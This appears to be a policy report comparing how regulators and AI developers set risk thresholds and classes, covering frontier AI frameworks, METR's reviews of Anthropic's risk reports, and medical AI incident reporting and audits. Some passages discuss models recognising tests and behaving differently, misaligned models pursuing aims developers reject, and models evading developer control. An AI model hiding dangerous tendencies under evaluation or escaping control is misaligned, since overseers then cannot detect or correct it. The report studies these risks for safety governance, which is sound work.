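operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but about an eighth of California's.

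A provider whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against theft. The provider can argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. In California, developers whose models cross the threshold and who have annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

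Compute is a useful measure because a developer knows how much a model will use before training it. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain that developers can forecast a large model's abilities from its compute, data and design, and prepare safeguards in time. The forecasts are less reliable for models that specialise in fields such as biology, and for models that do much of their reasoning while answering. A biology model trained with a hundredth of the EU's compute threshold might help a weapon-maker more than a chatbot trained with ten times the threshold. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but being under it is weak evidence that a specialised model is safe.

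### How the frameworks define a threshold

With a capability threshold, the developer tests for the dangerous ability instead of inferring it from the size of the training run. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026), OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025). In the EU, providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

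| Framework | Harms covered | Example of a threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmful action by misaligned models, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Stronger safeguards, and a published argument about the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High": the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release, and at the "critical" level during development too |
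| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and early work on misalignment | The model helps people with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm | A review, before release, of the case that the safeguards are enough |
| Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and other systemic risks the provider identifies | The provider sets its own measurable tiers, with a safety margin | The provider may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |

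OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model's help to what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. A developer using that baseline cannot argue that a new model adds nothing because other chatbots already give the same help.

Testing usually starts with automated questions and tasks. OpenAI treats these tests as stand-ins for the real ability and can follow them with closer study, such as experts probing the model or a trial with human participants. An internal group then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the leaders decide. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds, so a model should trigger an alert before it has the dangerous ability.

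Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The example in the table is the research threshold, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes as a doubling of the pace of progress "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the weapons threshold now covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

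The third version of the policy also dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic listed this among Anthropic's failings, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

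Flexibility helps when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also gives developers some of the control over classification that device makers have through intended-use statements. A developer cannot lower a frontier model's class by describing it as a wellness tool, but can by redefining the threshold. Mowshowitz expects companies to do this when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that the wording misses. He would still rather they honour thresholds as written, because a commitment is meant to bind the company when it would prefer to make an exception.

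### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

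- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes information a model outputs if people can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

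The risk that the model will contribute to such an incident has to be foreseeable, but the developer does not have to intend that contribution or know who the attacker would be. The definition gives no minimum probability. Because it covers development and storage as well as deployment, it can apply to a model that the company uses only internally, such as Model 2 in Anthropic's report.

### A model that fails to warn millions

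The first item in SB 53's list concerns help for someone making a weapon, and the other two concern what the model itself does. None covers a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Company frameworks have a similar emphasis. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by people. The company's risk reports have since added misaligned models, which act on aims their developers would reject. According to Mowshowitz, this threat model explicitly excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes". He objects that a system can do great damage through carelessness or as a side effect of some other aim.

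The chatbot in the earlier example has ten million conversations a day and gives dangerously false reassurance in one in a million of them, or 3,650 times a year. If one in 50 of the people who receive these answers died as a result, 73 people would die each year.

The 73 deaths do not meet SB 53's threshold of 50 people because they happen in separate incidents. If all 73 people died from one faulty update that made the chatbot stop recommending emergency care for a day, a regulator might call that a single incident, but false reassurance is still not a weapon, one of the listed kinds of crime or an escape from control.

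The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover the chatbot either. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A few deaths a week from bad advice would be serious for the company, but the framework wouldn't classify that risk.

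EU law covers a broader range of risks. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health that can spread at scale. The Code of Practice lists unreliable performance as a possible source of this risk, and signatories must look for risks beyond the four it names. A provider could therefore identify missed emergencies as a systemic risk and set a tier for them. However, the provider itself searches for risks and writes the tiers, so one that thinks only about weapons may never test for missed emergencies.

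Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) note in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that organisations can use one general-purpose model in many sectors at once, so the same weakness can cause failures in all of them. Small risks to individuals can also become a large-scale risk when they accumulate or occur together. If a hundred clinics each employ a nurse who underestimates the risk of stroke in young women, the nurses' weaknesses are separate, and a colleague may catch some of the errors. If all hundred clinics instead rely on one model with that weakness, a second opinion from the same model will probably repeat the error.

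Capability thresholds are also the wrong test for errors like failing to recognise a stroke. Developers use them to check whether a model can do something dangerous, so the most capable models get the strictest treatment. But a model misses a stroke because it lacks an ability. A weaker, cheaper model will probably miss more strokes while staying further below every threshold, so testing for this error would require a maximum miss rate as well as a maximum capability.

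Developers have good reasons to keep ordinary errors out of the catastrophic class. They can often correct a model within days of learning that it gives a dangerous answer, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Their best testers would also have less time for each risk if every foreseeable mistake were tested as thoroughly as weapons risks. These reasons support putting ordinary errors in a separate class with its own tests, but there may be no such class for a general chatbot that stays outside medical device law.

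### "Below the threshold" as a pass decision

When a developer finds that a model is below a threshold, it releases the model without the stronger safeguards. The finding is therefore a pass decision, and a single wrong one affects everyone the model could help to do harm and everyone it could be used against.

Such decisions can have a good record even if the test never detects a dangerous model, when dangerous models are rare. If two of 100 models have the dangerous ability, a test that clears all 100 is right 98 times. The negative predictive value of software that clears X-rays can be high for the same reason. A hospital can at least trace the patients its software cleared, but a developer may not learn that it wrongly cleared a model until somebody uses it for an attack, if it learns at all.

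A model can wrongly pass a test that draws out too little of its ability. A score reflects what the model did with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. For this reason, Caputo and colleagues describe capability tests as lower bounds on ability. They add that better tools or more computation when answering can make an already released model more dangerous. The required answer format can also change a model's score, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with triage.

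A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still believed that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. This informed judgement is weaker evidence of a limit than a test that the model failed.

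Anthropic has met the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on the report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top to be distinguished. The company therefore has to rely more on opinions about how its models perform in daily work. It still judged that its models had not doubled the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident than before.

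Some harms have no test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, and he warns against treating a list of dangers as complete. The report names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic designed its precautions with those eight in mind, so showing that they work on the eight is weaker evidence that they would work on a pathway missing from the list.

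The model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, safe models always pass, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and pass, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to about 6%. If every dangerous model recognises the test and passes, a pass leaves that chance at its original 10%.

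In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this awareness may weaken the results of alignment tests. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that awareness may be more common than it believes, but concludes that awareness only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz thinks the damage could be considerable, and even greater if the model is dangerous. His point is consistent with the calculation, in which only the dangerous models' ability to recognise the test matters.

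A developer can allow for some of these errors by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that grow with the measurement error and are larger in the higher tiers. The buffer also has to allow for progress between assessments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they estimate that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it more than triples in six months. At that rate, a company that assesses its models twice a year would have to act when this measure reached about a third of the dangerous level, and earlier if the test was inexact.

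### METR's reviews of Anthropic's judgement

In its August report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low, up from very low in its February report. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the new judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

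How long a model's class remains valid depends on why the model is safe. If its safeguards work, the same safeguards might also keep a more capable successor safe, but an argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with every release.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they would not, the methods are little help in telling low risk from high. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

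Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's review.

A second review came closer to disputing a pass decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning threshold is useful only if somebody notices when a model crosses it, and here the developer and a well-informed outsider could disagree about whether that had happened.

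METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders cannot check much of what it saw. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could itself increase risk. But readers must still trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

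Earlier reviews show that small choices in collecting the evidence matter a great deal. METR (2026), reviewing the research section of Anthropic's February report, criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey about what models could do. Anthropic had also wrongly counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

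Outside evaluators also had limited access before releases. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. By contrast, a notified body would usually expect to examine the maker's full technical documentation before certifying a class III device.

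### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the laboratory trial

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers known ones. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

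The company's recent history gives his doubt some support. He describes the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several release cycles. An alert level set one ordinary release below a threshold would have given no warning of a jump that large, because the earlier model would have been below the alert level and the next one already above the threshold. Testing at several points during training, as Caputo and colleagues recommend, divides the jump into smaller steps. It helps less if the new ability comes from tools or techniques that the developer adds at the end.

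For known weapons, an assessor can get more direct evidence by watching people work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a core set of biology tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

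In the trial, about 95% of the novices who had help from mid-2025 AI models still failed to complete the core laboratory tasks. The result is a reason not to infer real-world danger from written tests alone, since models had been scoring well on biology questions for some time.

The study was too small to show that the AI had no effect. The two percentages correspond to about four and five people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

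The trial also doesn't show that current models are safe, because its participants were novices using models that are now more than a year old. It gives no evidence about how much a model helps a trained biologist, so it has little bearing on Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace scarce experts in creating something new. For known weapons, other evidence suggests that models could increase the risk. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's performance, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

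An assessor who wants to use a trial like this to classify a model as below a threshold should first decide how large an improvement must be to matter, and then check that the trial could have detected one of that size. For weapons, even a modest improvement could matter, because one success among many attempts may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Modelling the risk or acting on the ability

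Caputo and colleagues want developers to estimate what harm a model would cause, "instead of simply whether a harmful capability exists". Their memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The assessor would trace the steps from the model's characteristics to a hazard, a hazardous situation and a harm, much as manufacturers do for medical devices under ISO 14971. The estimate would take into account how skilled the likely attackers are, how easily they could steal the model or get round its safeguards, and what they would do with it. Each tier would correspond to a probability of a given amount of harm. In the memo's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

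A risk model is more useful than a yes-or-no finding about ability because it accounts for safeguards and access. Two models may both be able to explain how to attack a water utility, but one may run behind safeguards on the developer's servers while anyone can download the other. A capability test gives both the same result. A risk model can also show which safeguard would reduce the danger most, so the developer doesn't work on one that attackers would get around.

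Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising field for estimating risk numerically, because existing systems record many attacks and small incidents will probably come before large ones. Biological attacks are much rarer. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by one percentage point, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model adds 10 expected deaths a year if there is one attempt every ten years, but 1,000 if there are ten attempts a year. An assessor may not know which rate is closer to the truth, in which case the tier depends on a guess about attackers rather than on anything the developer learned about the model.

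Misaligned models are even harder to class. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. A precise probability based on such evidence would look more reliable than it is. Caputo and colleagues accept part of this point. They recommend basing tiers on scenarios when numbers have unacceptably large error bars, and on capability when even that is impossible.

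The argument for acting on ability alone is that it relies less on the judgement of a developer with an interest in the result. The developer can test what the model does, but it has to estimate how many people would attack, whether its defences would hold and how much damage would follow. Slightly optimistic estimates at each step can together put the model in a much lower tier. If the developer halves each of these three factors, the estimated risk falls to an eighth.

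Safeguards are a particularly doubtful reason to put a model in a lower class. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A risk model from that period would have included protection that was partly missing. If the company had tested the classifiers with a planted request every week, it might have found the gap within days. Caputo and colleagues themselves say that if attackers can remove or get round the safeguards, extremely capable models may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the developer applies.

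Classing models by ability alone also has drawbacks. A threshold that ignores attackers and circumstances can heavily restrict a model that adds little danger, and vaccine researchers may lose a useful tool. Caputo and colleagues favor eventually weighing such benefits against the risks, but they think the measurements are not yet good enough.

For weapons and cyberattacks, it is probably better to class a model by its abilities and use the risk model to choose the safeguards. A developer that finds a dangerous ability, or cannot rule one out, would treat the model as over the threshold. It could use estimates about attackers to decide whether to spend more on preventing theft or on blocking requests, but not to lower the model's class. This follows IMDRF's rule of setting the category before the controls, and it limits the damage if those estimates are wrong.

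When the risk is a missed medical emergency, models should be ranked differently. The danger depends on how many people ask a model about symptoms, how often it is wrong, and whether those people have anyone else to ask. Tests of dangerous abilities don't measure any of these. The numbers are easier to get than those for bioterrorism, because the developer can count health conversations, test the model on cases with known answers, and estimate how many people a given miss rate would harm in a year. A tier based on that estimate could put a widely used model in a higher class than a more capable one that few people consult about their health.

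## Checking the class after deployment

A risk class depends on assumptions about who uses a system, which cases it handles and how it can fail. These assumptions can stop being true after release even if no one decides to change anything.

The way people use a system can change over time. If radiologists start skimming the films that triage software leaves unflagged, the software's worst error becomes much closer to that of a product that clears films by itself.

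The population can change too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the characteristics of the people a system assesses, from concept drift, a change in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. If the Swedish ambulance service took over a town with many more elderly residents, its tool would face covariate shift. A new virus that made a mild cough an early sign of serious illness would cause concept drift. Either way, the tool would keep ranking patients with no sign that its scores had become less accurate.

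Some errors are also hard to foresee. Ramaswamy and colleagues found only by testing that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappears when the user adds normal laboratory results, an error that few hazard analyses would have listed.

### When a missed case counts as an incident

Regulators learn about errors in products on sale mostly from incident reports. A case that a system misses can therefore help correct the system's class only if somebody recognises it as an incident.

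| Rules | What triggers a report | Time limit once the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| EU device vigilance | An incident that led or might lead, directly or indirectly, to death or a serious deterioration in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical device reporting | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm |
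| AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
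| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

These limits are short, but discovering a miss can take much longer. Suppose software misses an early lung cancer on an X-ray in January, and a different hospital diagnoses the patient in October. Even then, the maker's 15 days begin only if somebody asks for the January X-ray, sees the tumour on it, finds out that software wrote the report, and tells the maker.

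If someone does trace the miss, EU device law can cover it. *MDCG 2023-3*, a summary of EU guidance by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, says that a false, missing or delayed result can cause indirect harm, such as delayed treatment. The UK guidance in the NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* calls indirect harm the most probable outcome when medical software goes wrong.

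The definitions of an incident are still open to dispute. For laboratory tests, the definition quoted by Casus Consulting, a regulatory consultancy, includes harm from an action "taken or not taken" because of a result. For other devices, the definition centres on malfunctions and deteriorating performance, so the maker of X-ray software with a stated sensitivity of 95% could argue that missing one tumour in 20 is the promised performance and not an incident.

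The same problem arises under the US rules. Babic and colleagues argue that when a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, nobody can tell from that patient alone whether it malfunctioned. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but that pattern never appears in a report about one patient. Makers, importers and hospitals are legally required to report, while individual doctors and patients report voluntarily.

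Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes harm that a system indirectly leads to. Draft guidance from the European Commission would also help with missed cases. Its examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists this guidance as a draft.

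For AI systems that are medical devices, however, Article 73 requires makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights law. They report physical harm through the vigilance system for medical devices. The ambulance tool's maker would therefore report a death through that system if the tool is a medical device, and under Article 73 if it is not.

Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Even then, the providers of the moderation filter and the code-review tool would not have to report incidents under it. Providers may therefore keep to themselves the incidents that could show that a system belongs in a higher class.

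Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A death after a chatbot mistook a stroke for tiredness might qualify, but the family may never see the conversation. It is also unclear which other incidents the duty covers. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

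The state frontier laws would almost never cover a missed stroke. California defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk, injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, or certain kinds of deception by the model against its developer. New York has a shorter reporting deadline for similar events. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could notice that a developer never tests for missed emergencies, but only by looking beyond the risks the developer chose to list.

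### What the reports and recalls contain

Regulators receive few reports about problems with AI devices, and most concern a handful of products. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices in the FDA's database. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 (63%). About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date, so a regulator could hardly use them to tell whether a device performs worse in one kind of hospital.

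*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, found no reports or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI products, including 83 in a category of triage software. Babic and colleagues found two reports in that category, so the count may not be zero. Even a few reports from dozens of products over several years is far fewer than the products' error rates would suggest.

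A maker that files many reports may be more careful than others. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives to the FDA. Hardian Health counts 137 reports for HeartFlow's product category and considers the company an example to follow. A regulator who ranked products by number of reports would rank HeartFlow's among the most suspect.

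None of these studies counts the missed findings across all the reports. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) comes closest, identifying at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed.

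Individual reports show how such misses come to light. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who received a negative HeartFlow result in January 2019 and later had serious chest pain. Another scan showed that the first result was wrong, and the company blamed an analyst's mistake. In two other reports, a monitoring platform failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Neither case led to serious harm, but a similar silent failure could be fatal.

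Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an earlier study that traced 82% of 266 safety events to problems acquiring the data the AI needed. This is a good reason to list unreadable input separately in a hazard analysis.

Recalls show more about serious faults, but they don't separate missed findings from other errors either. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could be missed findings, false alarms or wrong readings. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, so the first review of the class should not wait for years.

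*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the fault for each of 40 recalled devices. Only three of these examples clearly describe missed findings: software with low sensitivity, a heart monitor that could not detect slow rhythms and pauses after a partial reset, and a laboratory test whose weak reagents caused false negatives.

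*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The most common type of problem, affecting 12 of the recalled devices, concerned how people used them, including in ways the maker did not expect. This supports checking actual use against the intended-use statement soon after launch. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, although other differences between the devices may explain part of that gap.

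Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's reports and the safety notices from 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search matched names, so it may have missed some reports or notices, but the result suggests that makers discover many faults in other ways.

The FDA doubts that users will notice errors. In December 2025, it announced a petition asking it to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from premarket review under certain conditions. Makers would have relied on their own monitoring plans instead. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petition claimed that radiologists readily detect changes in such software by looking at the images. The agency refused in April 2026, replying that the software's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true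 condition.

### Auditing the cases that a system passed

The most direct way to find cases the software wrongly passed is to have a person check a random sample of passed cases. For X-rays, the radiologist should not know the software's answer. The hospital should also mix in flagged films, because a radiologist who expects every film to be normal will look less carefully. Checking before the reports go out also protects the patients in the sample.

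An audit that finds no misses doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *p* of all passes is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find no miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column of the table assumes that a radiologist reads ten films an hour.

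| Passed cases audited, no misses found | 95% upper limit on wrong passes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 hours |

Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes is wrong therefore takes one radiologist nearly two years of work, and the audit must find no misses. A single miss among the 30,000 raises the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300. The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every miss and that the provider doesn't change the software in the meantime. Hospitals can share the work, but their pooled result describes the average hospital and could hide one where the software performs badly.

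Smaller audits are still useful for detecting a collapse in performance. In the earlier example of 100,000 X-rays, the program with 50% sensitivity wrongly passed about 1 film in 120. An audit of 1,000 passed films would find about eight misses, and almost always at least one. The same audit would find no misses 19% of the time with the 90% program and 85% of the time with the 99% program, so a clean result is little evidence of which of those two the hospital has.

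The limit applies to the share of passes that are wrong, which can look reassuringly small when true cases are rare, so an assessor should convert it into a sensitivity. Suppose the software has correctly flagged 900 critical findings and passed 59,500 films, and an audit of 1,000 passed films finds no misses. Up to 3 in 1,000 passes, or about 178 films, could still be wrong, so the sensitivity could be as low as 900 out of 1,078, or 83%.

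### Later outcomes and planted cases

Operators can check every case their system passed, without rereading any, by linking the cases to later records. A hospital can match the X-rays its software passed against a cancer registry, and an ambulance service can check which patients its software did not mark went into intensive care within a day. A software company can trace each fault that customers find to the change that introduced it, then check whether the code-review tool approved that change.

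This takes time, since a cancer may not appear in a registry until two years after the film. It also finds only misses that led to a recorded event, and some recorded events will be unrelated to any error. A patient can develop pneumonia the week after a truly normal X-ray, so someone has to review the original film before counting a miss. For the moderation filter, the network may never learn what happened to the person who wrote the message.

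The maker often can't link the records alone because hospitals and public registries hold them. Makers have also had little practice in following patients. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), hardly any cleared AI devices have evidence about patient outcomes. A buyer can write access to such records and a date for the first comparison into the contract.

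Planted test cases require far fewer checks than random audits because every one is a true case. If the system catches all of 300 planted tumours, its miss rate for such tumours is below 1% by the rule of three. Random audits would have to cover tens of thousands of passed films to include that many real tumours. But planted cases test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought of. Testers can improve the set by adding each real miss that an audit or outcome check finds, and unreadable inputs as well as difficult ones.

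Planted cases can also cause harm. A fictitious stroke patient in a live dispatch queue could take an ambulance from a real patient, so the service should test the ranking on a copy of the queue and test the dispatchers in a simulation.

### Correcting a wrong class

Article 80 of the AI Act covers listed systems that providers have declared not high-risk under an Article 6(3) exemption. If a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think such a system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. A provider that fails to do so faces fines, as does one that misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Authorities can use the EU database of registered systems to decide which ones to check.

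Article 80 doesn't help with a system whose use is missing from Annex III, such as the moderation filter. The Commission would have to add that use to the list. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider, among other factors, the harm such systems have already caused, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. Since Article 73 doesn't require providers of unlisted systems to report, the evidence for listing them may build up slowly.

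The European Commission can move a whole group of medical devices to another class in response to new scientific evidence or vigilance data. In 2022, it moved machines that stimulate the brain without a medical purpose to class III. National authorities can also act against a single manufacturer that misclassified its product.

The FDA can reclassify a type of device when it has new information, after publishing a proposal, consulting an expert panel and considering comments. In 2008, the agency warned of complications from surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, but it did not move the mesh from class II to class III until 2016. The change took more than seven years even though patients had pain and bleeding they could report. Patients whom software has wrongly cleared may have nothing to report until much later.

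A change of use can also make a different organisation responsible. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. For example, an ambulance service might buy software that transcribes calls and highlights keywords. The Commission's draft treats this software as not high-risk. If the service then uses the keywords to rank callers automatically, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to complete the conformity assessment. The original provider must provide documentation and assistance, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

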